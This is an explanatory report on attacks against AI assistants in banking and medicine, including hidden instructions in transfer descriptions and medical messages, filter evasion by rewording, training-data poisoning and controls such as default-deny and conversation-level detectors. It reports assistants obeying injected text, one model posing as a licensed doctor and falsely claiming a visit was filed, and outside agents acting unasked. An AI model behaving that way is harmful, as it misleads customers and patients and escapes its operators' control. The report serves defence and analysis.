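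Blue41 sells software that monitors AI assistants, so its account of the test is also an advertisement. But the weakness it describes is real, and researchers found a similar one at another bank three months later.

### What went into the model

bunq has about 20 million customers. It launched the assistant, Finn, in December 2023 to replace the search function in its app, according to Wilson (2026), in *How bunq's Finn Evolved From AI Search to a Multilingual Financial Assistant*. Customers could ask what they spent on groceries in an average month, for example. Finn now also deals with about 97% of customer support, by bunq's count.

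An assistant like this answers a question by gathering text from several places and passing it all to a language model. The table shows a simplified version of what the model might receive when a customer asks to see recent transactions.

| Text | Who wrote it | Should it be able to give the model instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the assistant | The bank | Yes |
| The question | The customer | Yes, within the bank's rules |
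| Dates and amounts | The bank's software | No |
| Descriptions of incoming payments | Anyone who has sent the customer money | No |

The model has no reliable way to enforce the last column, because everything arrives as one sequence of text.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack that starts when the attacker sends a customer €0.02 with a carefully worded description. When the customer later asks the assistant a routine question, the software fetches this transfer along with the others, and the model follows the description as if it were an instruction. In the test, the assistant then showed the customer a fake message from the bank asking them to log in again.

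The description in the bank's records was harmless until the software put it into the model's input, where it became an instruction. The attacker needed no malware and no access to the customer's phone.

### What the attacker gained

The attacker gained some control over a message inside the bank's own app. The message could mention the customer's real transactions, even though the attacker couldn't see them. An ordinary phishing email has neither advantage. Customers may also be less suspicious of a bank's assistant than of other chatbots. A survey bunq published in March, *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026), found this among Irish users.

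The attacker did not get the customer's password or money, and Vissers and Van hamme report no theft of data. The customer still had to ask a question that brought up the transfer, believe the reply and enter their details. In the Hacker News forum discussion *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*, tvissers (2026), who appears to be Vissers, agreed that this was not a one-click account takeover. But he pointed out that the customer didn't need to ask about the suspicious transfer, since any question that made the assistant fetch recent transactions was enough.

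The attack could still be profitable at scale. Suppose an attacker sends €0.02 to each of 100,000 customers, 20% of them ask about recent payments, the model follows the hidden instruction half the time, and 5% of the customers who see the fake request fall for it. The attacker would get 500 sets of login details for €2,000, or €4 each. These percentages are invented. A bank would have a good chance of noticing 100,000 tiny transfers with similar descriptions, but it might not notice a few hundred aimed at wealthy customers.

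Blue41 didn't publish a success rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the attack worked. It also didn't name the model. bunq uses software that switches between models from different suppliers, according to Anthropic's *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude*, and some of these models may have been more resistant than others.

The damage would be greater if the assistant could make payments. Anthropic, one of those suppliers, says Finn can already carry out some banking operations for customers who ask. It says bunq hopes to add support for simple conversational requests, such as moving €50 into savings.

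### bunq's account and the fix

bunq seems to have made no public statement about the test. According to its help page *How does Finn safeguard my privacy?*, the bank stores each customer's data separately, and Finn uses only the data of the customer who is asking. That should stop one customer from reading another's records, but it wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker's text arrives as part of the victim's own data.

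According to the page, Finn also starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. This would keep a hidden instruction from carrying over, but the transfer would still be in the customer's records, and the assistant could fetch it again in a later conversation.

Vissers and Van hamme say they discussed several remedies with bunq: giving the model fewer untrusted fields, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links and watching for unusual replies. They then checked with the bank that its changes had solved the problem, but don't say what those changes were. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained about the omission in the thread that tvissers started. Without knowing the fix, other banks can't copy it, and outsiders can't judge whether a differently worded description would get through.

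Readers in the same thread noticed on 11 June that the case study had disappeared from Blue41's website. A later version from Blue41 is nearly identical but calls the customer "a leading European bank". The company gives no reason for the change.

### A second bank

In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Positive Security tried the new assistant at their company's bank, which they don't name. Their *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how they got the assistant to include working code in a reply, which the customer's browser then ran. This type of flaw, called cross-site scripting, has long been known.

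This was more serious than a phishing message, because the code ran while the customer was logged in and could send requests to the bank as the customer. The researchers used it only to fetch the customer's email address. They believe multi-factor authentication was the only remaining protection against an attacker emptying the account.

The researchers hid the code in an invoice that a customer might upload, and in the references of two one-cent transfers. Payment references can't contain some of the characters that such code needs, so an ordinary banking website would have been fairly safe, but the model filled in the missing characters. The transfer demonstration was incomplete because the researchers repeated some of the hidden instructions in their own question to the assistant, to avoid sending too many suspicious payments through a live system.

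The researchers reported the flaw on 13 July, and by 15 July the bank's website was displaying any code in the assistant's replies as plain text. This fix stops the code from running, and it is easy to verify because it doesn't depend on what the model does. By itself, though, it wouldn't stop a hidden instruction from producing a false message.

### Why word filters are weak

bunq's assistant already had filters when Blue41 tested it. A crude injection, such as one telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, triggered them with high confidence. The successful description contained no such phrase and looked much like ordinary payment text. It became dangerous only when the model read it together with the customer's question, and a filter that checks each description on its own can't see that combination.

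A stricter filter would catch more attacks but would also block more honest payment descriptions, because people sometimes include instructions in them, such as "please confirm when this arrives". The other bank's filters also blocked some blunt attempts, but the Positive Security researchers got around them by rewording their requests.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection but now considers the name misleading, because it suggests that the same fix will work. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the customer's data separately, so that nothing in the data can become a command. Willison says people have spent nearly four years looking for an equivalent for language models without finding one.

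Some models learn in training to give more weight to the operator's rules than to other text. This makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee that they'll fail. According to *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026), AWS and the security training organisation SANS treat instructions in a prompt as suggestions and recommend default-deny, which means blocking every action that the operator hasn't specifically allowed.

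The problem extends beyond banks. In July 2026, four research teams misled AI agents in four different ways within ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to the same flaw. One target was Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser.

### Designing for a model that gets fooled

*AI's convenience cost. The impact of the lethal trifecta on organizations today* (Barlow, 2026) quotes Willison explaining the "lethal trifecta", his rule of thumb for limiting the damage. An agent is dangerous if it can access private information, reads text that an attacker can supply, and can send data back to the attacker. He says the only fix is to remove one of the three.

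A banking assistant needs private information to be useful, so a bank would normally remove one of the other two parts of Willison's trifecta, either exposure to untrusted content or the ability to send data out. But the trifecta is about stolen data, and the bunq attack didn't require the assistant to send anything out, because the customer would have typed a password into a fake page. An assistant can therefore avoid the trifecta and still mislead people.

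A more thorough approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. One contributor to the tvissers thread describes FIDES, a research system from Microsoft that labels each piece of data by how far it can be trusted and who may see it. The decision-making model receives a placeholder instead of the untrusted text, and can pass the placeholder to a second model that has few or no tools. Ordinary software checks the labels before any tool runs.

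Suppose a customer asks how much they spent on groceries in May. The second model reads each description and can return only one word from a fixed list, such as "groceries" or "rent", and ordinary software adds up the amounts. A hostile description could cause its own transfer to be miscategorised, which might distort the total, but it couldn't write a message to the customer or start a payment. If the customer wants to see the descriptions, the app can display them without sending them through a model. This design makes the assistant less flexible, because somebody has to decide in advance what the second model may return.

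The table shows how various controls would have affected the bunq attack.

| Control | Effect on the fake login request | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Omit descriptions unless the question needs them | Blocks it for questions about dates and amounts | Questions about what a payment was for |
| Let a second model read descriptions and return only a category | Blocks it | Wrong categories |
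| Allow links only to the bank's own pages | Removes the link to a fake page | A false phone number, or a request to type a password into the chat |
| Check permissions outside the model | None, because the assistant took no action | Misleading replies |
| Have the customer confirm each action | None, for the same reason | Customers who believe the false message |

The last two controls matter more as assistants gain the power to act. The permission check should use the customer's identity and fixed limits, such as allowing transfers only between the customer's own accounts. The confirmation should show the payee and amount from the stored payment, for the reasons given in the section on altered audio.

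Blue41 also recommends monitoring, which it sells. If an assistant suddenly includes outside links or stops showing some transactions, an attacker may be controlling it, and monitoring could reveal this even if the wording of the attack is new. An independent test of how often monitoring works would still help. Blue41's other recommendations are mostly changes that a bank's own engineers could make.

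### Attacks by the person in the chat

Direct injection is easier to refine by trial and error, because the attacker sees every reply. The sender of a hostile transfer doesn't see the victim's chat, but could open an account at the same bank and practise there.

The more important difference is that an instruction hidden in a transfer reaches an assistant working for the victim, so the attacker can use the victim's powers. Someone who attacks the assistant directly is normally logged in as themselves, so a well-designed assistant would only let them misuse their own account. Direct injection becomes dangerous when the assistant can do things its user should not be able to do.

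That seems to have happened at Meta. Positive Security cites a June 2026 report that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts, and says that in some cases an attacker may only have to ask the bot to send a password reset link to a different email address. An attacker doesn't need clever wording if the software behind the bot doesn't check who owns the account.

*Hacking AI customer service agents*, from Intigriti, a company that runs programmes paying researchers to report security flaws, describes a less obvious way to use someone else's permissions. The attacker gets a company's AI support agent to email the victim with an instruction in the subject line. If the victim is on holiday, their out-of-office reply repeats that subject line. The agent then receives a genuine email from the victim's address containing the attacker's instruction, and may carry it out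 as the victim's own request.

Checks for forged senders don't help, because the reply came from the victim's mail server. A bank could prevent this by ignoring automatic replies, but it would be safer not to treat any email as permission to change an account. The agent could answer general questions by email and ask the customer to log in for anything else. It also shouldn't be able to email addresses chosen by an attacker.

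Some chatbots accept a conversation history that the user can change. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports that the security firm Pen Test Partners found such a flaw in Eurostar's chatbot. It properly checked only the latest messages, so a user could insert a malicious instruction into earlier ones. Eurostar said that customer data was never at risk, and the flaws have since been dealt with. The problem may be common. Intelligibberish's *Your Customer Service Chatbot Is a Security Hole* (2026) summarises a study of 17 chatbot plugins, used on more than 10,000 websites, whose flaws included letting attackers forge the conversation history. A company can prevent this by keeping the history on its own server instead of accepting the user's copy.

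### Scoring the whole conversation

An attack can also consist of several messages that each look harmless. Yu and Guo (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, try to catch such attacks the way banks catch card fraud, by looking at recent behaviour as well as the latest event.

Their detector calculates 42 features from the conversation so far, much like the aggregated features in a fraud detector. Some describe the latest message, and others count failed actions, record whether an email is going to a new recipient, or measure how quickly the agent is moving towards riskier tools. An XGBoost model turns the features into a risk score *r*, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

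allow if r < τ₁; restrict if τ₁ ≤ r < τ₂; block if r ≥ τ₂

"Restrict" can mean asking the user for confirmation or turning off some of the agent's tools. The check happens before the agent uses a tool.

The researchers generated 12,000 conversations from templates and kept 2,400 for testing, half of them attacks. In the simplest attack, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails data to an outsider. The detector scored each conversation after every turn.

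| Detector | Recall | Precision | Reduction in successful attacks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.25 | 1.00 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Latest message only | 0.15 | 1.00 | 15% | 43.0 ms |
| Last three turns | 0.55 | 0.99 | 77% | 43.1 ms |
| Whole conversation | 0.66 | 0.90 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

A detector with a recall of 0.66 can stop 92% of attacks because an attack can take several turns, and the detector only needs to flag one of them before the damage happens. Suppose an attack takes four turns and would do its damage on the fourth. A detector that flags only the third and fourth turns has a recall of 50% for that conversation, but it still stops the attack.

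The low recall for single messages is to be expected, as Yu and Guo acknowledge, because they built the data with the signs of an attack spread across several turns. The keyword rules cut successful attacks by 68%, far more than the language-model detector that read only the latest message. This was probably because the templates contained telltale file names, which a real attacker could avoid.

The definition of an attack also made detection easier. The researchers labelled a conversation as an attack if it led to someone reading a sensitive file and sending data outside, or to an unauthorised privileged command. One of the detector's features counts the turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something outside, so the detector was nearly given the label. All the conversations came from the same set of templates, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work with real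 customers or against an attacker who knew the features.

The detector would probably have missed the bunq attack, which needed only one question and one reply and didn't involve a risky tool. The features meant to catch hostile outside content, such as a payment description, didn't help in the experiment. When the researchers removed them, the reduction in successful attacks rose slightly, from 94% to 97%. (In the main test, the full detector's reduction was 92%.) The templates may have contained few attacks in which those features mattered.

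As with cloned voices, precision would fall sharply in real use, where attacks are rare. Attacks made up half of the test conversations. If they also made up half of the checks, a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.66 mean that the detector flagged about 7% of harmless checks. If only 100 of a million checks came from attacks, it would flag 66 of them, along with about 73,000 harmless checks. A bank could tolerate so many false alarms only if most alarms led to something minor, such as an extra confirmation. But at 4.6 milliseconds, the check is fast enough to run before every action, and a bank could train the same kind of model on its own conversations.

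### Customers who bring their own agents

A bank can redesign its own assistant, but it has no control over the ones its customers use. Mills (October 2026) reported in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* that major US banks had detected outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent their username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to be taking actions the customer hadn't asked for.

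The report relies mainly on unnamed sources and gives no figures for cases or losses. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, according to those sources, but the bank said it had not seen any "rogue" ones on its platforms. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are also restricting outside agents.

Hidden instructions can mislead these agents too. A customer's agent that logs in and reads the list of transactions also reads their descriptions, even if the bank keeps those descriptions from its own assistant. The agent may also read the customer's email and browse the web, which gives attackers more places to leave instructions. The identity-checking company Callsign cites tests by the security firm Zscaler in July 2026, in which hidden instructions on web pages got 4 of 26 models to make payments. Zscaler also found criminals planting such instructions on ordinary websites. There appears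 to be no documented case of an attacker using a bank transfer this way against a customer's own agent.

Most banks have allowed or are moving towards read-only access, which prevents the worst outcome by letting an agent see an account but not move money. But a read-only agent that can also send email still has all three parts of Willison's trifecta, and an attacker might get it to send out the customer's account details.

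Legitimate AI agents also make fraud harder to detect. Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that banks built their fraud controls assuming a human was behind every session. Software that logged in and clicked through pages at inhuman speed was therefore a good sign of a thief.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that thieves run 100 of 100,000 sessions and automate 80 of them, while honest customers automate only 20. Four out of five automated sessions are then fraudulent. If customers start using agents for another 2,000 sessions, the fraudulent share falls to about 4%, although the thieves haven't changed anything. The same could happen on the phone, where an anti-spoofing detector might correctly identify a synthetic voice that belongs to an honest customer's agent.

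American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a survey by the fraud-prevention company Darwinium in which 52% of banks said they couldn't tell good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40% across industries. One bank executive told Mills that it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent. Even knowing that wouldn't be enough, because an authorised agent might be following a stranger's instructions.

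Banks would have to guess less if agents identified themselves and had their own limited access. The brokerage Robinhood offers something like this. Its accounts for agents keep the money separate from the customer's other funds, limit what the agent can do and include a switch to shut it off, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. A hidden instruction could then cost the customer at most the balance of that account, although Robinhood leaves the customer to bear that loss.

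## Attacks on medical chat assistants

Text in a medical record, a scan or a web page could mislead a medical assistant much as text in a bank transfer misled bunq's assistant. The medical assistant might then give dangerous advice, such as to take a drug that causes birth defects. If it can renew prescriptions, it might also send a harmful one to the pharmacy. This is riskier than bad advice, which does harm only if somebody acts on it, because the assistant has already started the process of getting the drug to the patient.

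Attackers could have different aims. A patient who wants a drug gains little from fooling the assistant unless it can prescribe. A company that sells a supplement might plant text on a web page so that assistants recommend its product to other people. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, describe other places to hide such text, including images and their metadata, which could arrive with a referral from another clinic. A thief might want patient records. Someone who campaigns against vaccines could publish false articles and hope that developers use them as training data, which requires no access to any assistant.

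### Hidden instructions in a consultation

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, in 216 simulated consultations. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one on every model three times with an attack and three times without.

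Each consultation had six turns. The software added hidden instructions to the patient's message in the third turn, and the attack succeeded if the model made the unsafe recommendation in the fourth. The researchers checked whether the model still made the recommendation in the sixth turn. Some instructions used details of the patient's case to make a poor treatment sound reasonable. For treatments that models normally refuse to recommend, the instructions cited made-up studies or guidelines.

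| Unsafe recommendation | Made in turn 4 | Still made in turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng, for conditions from diabetes to cancer | 45 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Oxycodone for a cough, headache or toothache | 33 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Meperidine with an antidepressant that makes it dangerous | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| All | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

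Without an attack, the models made an unsafe recommendation in the fourth turn of only 4 of 108 consultations. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide all three times. It also changed its mind more often, repeating the bad advice in 14 of 36 consultations, compared with 30 for GPT-4o-mini and 31 for Gemini. (The abstract gives a success rate of 91.7% for the most harmful scenarios, but that figure seems to belong to the next level down. The list of scenarios implies 93.3%.)

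The oxycodone result for the sixth turn is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models also gave mildly inappropriate advice about opioids in 10 of the 36 consultations without an attack. The attack may therefore account for fewer than half of the 18 cases. The 94.4% figure also comes from only 12 scenarios, and running the same script three times provides less evidence than testing three different patients.

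The ginseng result is the most worrying in practice, because a seller could profit each time an assistant recommends the product. It is hard to see who would profit from giving thalidomide to a stranger. The models also repeated the ginseng advice more often than any other.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a malicious browser extension could add the hidden instructions. But an extension that can rewrite a patient's messages could probably also rewrite the replies on the screen, so the patient would be at risk even if the model ignored the instructions. The experiment is more useful as a warning about hostile text that reaches a model by another route, such as a record or a web page. Lee and colleagues didn't test those routes, and a model might be less likely to follow instructions in a document than in the patient's own message. They also tested general-purpose models without the extra checks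 that a medical product might have.

### Newer models

In October 2025 the same team tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models, with the hidden instructions in the patient's first message. The attack succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In the other run, Claude began to follow the instructions and then corrected itself. None of the three recommended thalidomide without an attack. With so few runs, even a perfect score is consistent with a true success rate of only about 50%, but the results still show that the problem wasn't limited to small, cheap models.

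All six models now have successors. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, has published a test of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Simple role-play led the model to present itself as a doctor with a Pennsylvania medical licence. It diagnosed a suspicious mole from a photograph, wrote a referral and told the user that the visit had been "documented, signed, and filed". A chatbot can write those words without any connection to a medical records system, so the test shows that the model gave a bad answer, not that it filed anything. It is also a single demonstration, with no success rate. Comparable tests of the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find, so it isn't clear how much those models have improved.

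### False articles in the training data

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who publishes false medical material. The researchers replaced a small share of The Pile, a public collection of text that developers use to train language models, with medical misinformation.

Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words or parts of words) with false medical text made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, that is a million tokens, or roughly eight novels. The researchers poisoned the material on some medical concepts and left others unchanged for comparison. Clinicians who didn't know which models had been trained on the false text then judged whether the models' answers could harm a patient.

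The poisoned models gave harmful answers more often than the clean ones did, but that doesn't mean most of their answers were harmful. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* overstated the finding when it reported that the entire training set becomes likely to spread errors.

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. One likely reason is that these benchmarks cover the whole of medicine, while the false text concerned only a few subjects. If five questions on a 1,000-question exam were about vaccines, a model that got all five wrong would lose only half a percentage point. Multiple-choice questions may also miss errors that appear when a model explains something in its own words.

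A hospital could have the same problem if it fine-tunes a model, that is, trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports tests of this kind of poisoning in disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment. Again, the poisoned data did not markedly degrade the models' general performance. An attacker would probably need far fewer false records than for a web-sized collection, but would have to get them into the hospital's data.

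### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that checks a model's answers against a medical knowledge graph. The graph stores facts as links between concepts, such as a link marked "treats" between metformin and type 2 diabetes. Software picks out the medical claims in an answer and flags the answer if any of them is missing from the graph.

This check caught about 90% of the harmful content, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a summary on the technology site Hackster. It can work even if nobody knows the model is poisoned, because the graph is separate from the model. It should also catch some of the bad advice that prompt injection produces, although the study didn't test that.

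A graph of general facts has gaps, though. A claim that a drug treats a disease may be true even when the drug is dangerous for a particular patient, such as one who is pregnant or has kidney failure. A graph without doses wouldn't catch a tripled dose. A graph might also flag a correct answer about a treatment too new to be in it.

An attacker could also poison the graph, since developers often build such graphs from published papers. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigated whether an attacker could use a language model to write malicious text that would do this. A hospital would therefore be safer with a graph whose sources somebody has reviewed than with one that automatically takes in every new paper.

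Babatunde Carew, who reviewed the poisoning study for clinicians, considers its use of only one training dataset a significant limitation. Commercial developers may also filter out much of the false text before training, and the simulation doesn't show how much would get through. However, an attacker may not need to poison the training data, because one convincing false page could be enough to mislead an assistant that searches the web before it answers.

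### The prescription assistant in Utah

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system handle routine prescription renewals. The system belongs to Doctronic, which also offers a public medical chatbot and video appointments with doctors. Mindgard tested the public chatbot that same month.

According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the testers used false regulatory updates to change what the chatbot treated as established medical knowledge. Its answers then included claims that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines and that methamphetamine was an unrestricted treatment. It also tripled the standard dose of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone. Mindgard says it reported the problem on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January that the flaws remained, and the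 chatbot's company closed the report again.

Mindgard did not show that these attacks could affect a real prescription. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says the Utah system is built differently, takes medications from the patient's records and can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed. He accepts that a researcher might get a chatbot to say it will change a dose, but says this doesn't change the prescription. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

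Pavelle is right to distinguish what the chatbot says from what the system does. But nobody seems to have published an independent attack on the Utah version, so the public has only Doctronic's word for how well that version keeps the two separate.

The chatbot's clinical notes were one way a bad answer could lead to a harmful action. Most of the testers' changes lasted only for one session, but SC Media reports that they could also alter a note, including by adding the tripled dose, and that the note could then go to a human clinician for approval. A doctor should notice such a large dose of OxyContin, and Doctronic doesn't prescribe controlled drugs anyway, but a smaller change to a more ordinary drug would be easier to miss.

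Utah replied on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state's AI office concluded that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users" and that hard stops prevented the unauthorised supply of controlled drugs. The conclusion about hard stops is relevant to an attack, but the one about harm is less so because an attacker isn't a typical user.

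### What a dishonest patient could change

The state's contract with the company, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes the steps in a renewal. The last column below is an assessment of each step, not a test result.

| Step | Where the information comes from | What a dishonest patient could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | An outside company, such as ID.me | Try to impersonate someone |
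| Photo of the bottle or label | The patient | Alter the photo |
| Prescription history | Surescripts, a national prescription database | Very little |
| Questions about health | The patient | Lie |
| List of permitted drugs | Fixed in advance | Nothing, if ordinary software enforces it |

If these checks work as described, a patient could normally get at most another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. A photo of a label altered to show a higher dose should conflict with the database, and the case should then go to a doctor.

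The health questions are the weakest point, because someone who wants to stay on a drug can deny having side effects. A human doctor who renews a prescription without an examination has the same problem, but may have the patient's test results or notes from a recent visit. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a dispensing record can lack this information, including a recent pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment, but does not recommend refusing patients who decline both.

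### Short drug lists

A default-deny rule for prescriptions permits only a short list of drugs. Even if a patient completely fools the chatbot, ordinary software can refuse to send a prescription for any drug that isn't on the list.

However, this protection depends on which drugs are on the list. Pavelle told MedCity News that he didn't know of a large black market for statins, which lower cholesterol. But the contract's list of 192 drugs also includes a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. A patient would still need an existing prescription for it, and Utah has since changed the list, so the drug may no longer be on it.

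Other drugs on the list are dangerous for medical reasons. The memorandum states that the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it recommends a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and names kidney function as relevant to metformin, which is also on the list. It proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and asking patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each renewal. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Utah has since removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats.

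The questions about bleeding will help honest patients who haven't realised that a symptom matters. They won't stop a patient who lies, but the proposal also calls for recent test results and regular visits to a doctor, which are harder to fake.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, considers most of the drugs low risk but warns about scope creep. Utah has already approved a pilot by another AI company. Each drug a state adds to such a list increases the harm a successful attack could do, even if the model hasn't changed.

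### Review by doctors and pharmacists

Under the contract, a doctor checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor checks each renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

A doctor who checks a prescription before it is issued can stop a bad one, provided that the doctor doesn't rely on the chatbot's note about the case. If an attacker has changed the note, a doctor who reads nothing else may approve the change. The doctor should therefore see the original prescription and the pharmacy record next to the note, with any differences marked. The reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, so they have ready access to the system but are less independent than outside reviewers would be.

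Early results were fairly reassuring about ordinary mistakes. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. When its doctors disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as no more than "minor-to-moderate". Zach Boyd, the head of Utah's AI office, told Perrone that the system had been overly cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

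Pharmacists provide another check. Doctronic must tell them which renewals came from the AI, and they can refer any of these to a doctor. A pharmacist may know the patient or notice that a drug doesn't fit with the others the patient collects. But the pharmacist doesn't see the whole conversation, and a renewal for a familiar drug at the usual dose gives little reason for suspicion.

### Staged release

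A staged release limits how many patients an unexpected fault can affect. It is less effective against attackers, who can wait for the later stages. If doctors find no serious mistakes among the first 250 patients, the true rate for similar patients could still be as high as about 1.2%. The result would be even weaker evidence of safety against attacks, because those patients may have included no attackers.

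Sampling also gives weak protection against a rare attack. If doctors review 5% of renewals at random, they have a 5% chance of seeing any one fraudulent renewal and about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of ten. Reviewing 10% raises the latter chance to about 65%. By the time a doctor sees a fraudulent renewal, the patient may have taken the drug for weeks. Doctronic could improve the odds by choosing riskier cases for review, such as those with an altered photo, a sudden change in the patient's answers or text that resembles instructions to the model.

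In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. "There is a reason prescription refills require physician authorization," they wrote, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

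That answer was good at the time, but it won't apply once the first stage ends. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, when Perrone reported that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. Before the switch, the state could have outside testers attack the Utah version itself, using invented patients and a test pharmacy. The testers should count how many wrong prescriptions reach the pharmacy rather than how many alarming things the chatbot says.

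## Deceiving staff instead of the model: the Fideuram fraud

Doctronic relies on doctors and pharmacists to catch bad renewals its software misses, and banks similarly rely on senior staff to check their largest transfers. In February 2026 fraudsters persuaded the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, to have about €95 million sent abroad. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), they didn't need to break into any computer system.

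The newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story on 25 September. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that both banks declined to comment. The public account therefore comes from unnamed sources and press reports of a court order that froze some of the money, and much of that account remains alleged.

### Three days in February

*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) is the most detailed account. It appeared on a little-known website, but it describes the court order at length and its figures add up.

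On 23 February the chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. It came from a number Molesini didn't recognise, but the tone and the references were familiar. The sender wanted help with the urgent purchase of a foreign bank, which had to go through Fideuram so that the news wouldn't leak. (Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) gives a different pretext, that technical problems were stopping Intesa from paying directly.)

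A man then contacted Molesini, posing as Paolo Nastasi, a real lawyer at A&O Shearman who had nothing to do with the fraud. The impostor asked for a confidentiality agreement and sent eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper, along with a power of attorney apparently signed by Intesa's leaders.

Meanwhile, someone posing as the company's chief executive told Fideuram's head of finance and treasury to expect a request from Molesini for urgent, confidential transfers. When the request came, it and the earlier message seemed to confirm each other.

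| Date | Transfers | Recipient | Total (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | Vertentarticulada, a Portuguese company | 4.98 |
| 24 February | 6 | Other Portuguese companies | 47.64 |
| 25 February | 4 | Goldspring, with an account in Hong Kong | 42.57 |

The figure for 24 February was calculated by subtracting the others from the total of €95.18 million. If these numbers are right, more than half the money went to Portuguese companies, although Reuters' sources said it went mainly to China and Hong Kong.

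Accounts also differ on who first noticed the fraud. Reuters and il Giornale credit Fideuram's own checks, while Williams reports that the Portuguese bank Banco BPI raised the alarm on 25 February and that Fideuram's checks followed.

### How much is still missing

Fideuram recovered all €42.57 million sent to Hong Kong, and the authorities blocked another €13.1 million at Banco BPI. That leaves about €39.5 million missing, the loss reported in La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai*. Reuters' sources said €36 million was missing and roughly €53 million had been recovered, but those figures add up to only €89 million. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports €59 million recovered, which fits the total but not the individual recoveries it lists. The fraudsters reportedly converted the missing money into cryptocurrency.

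Prosecutors in Milan are investigating a 48-year-old Israeli man, whom they found by tracing at least $4,260 of the converted money to an online casino account in his name. It is still unclear whether he controlled the account, and Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) notes that the name might belong to a false identity. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons. Neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation.

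### Did the fraudsters clone a voice?

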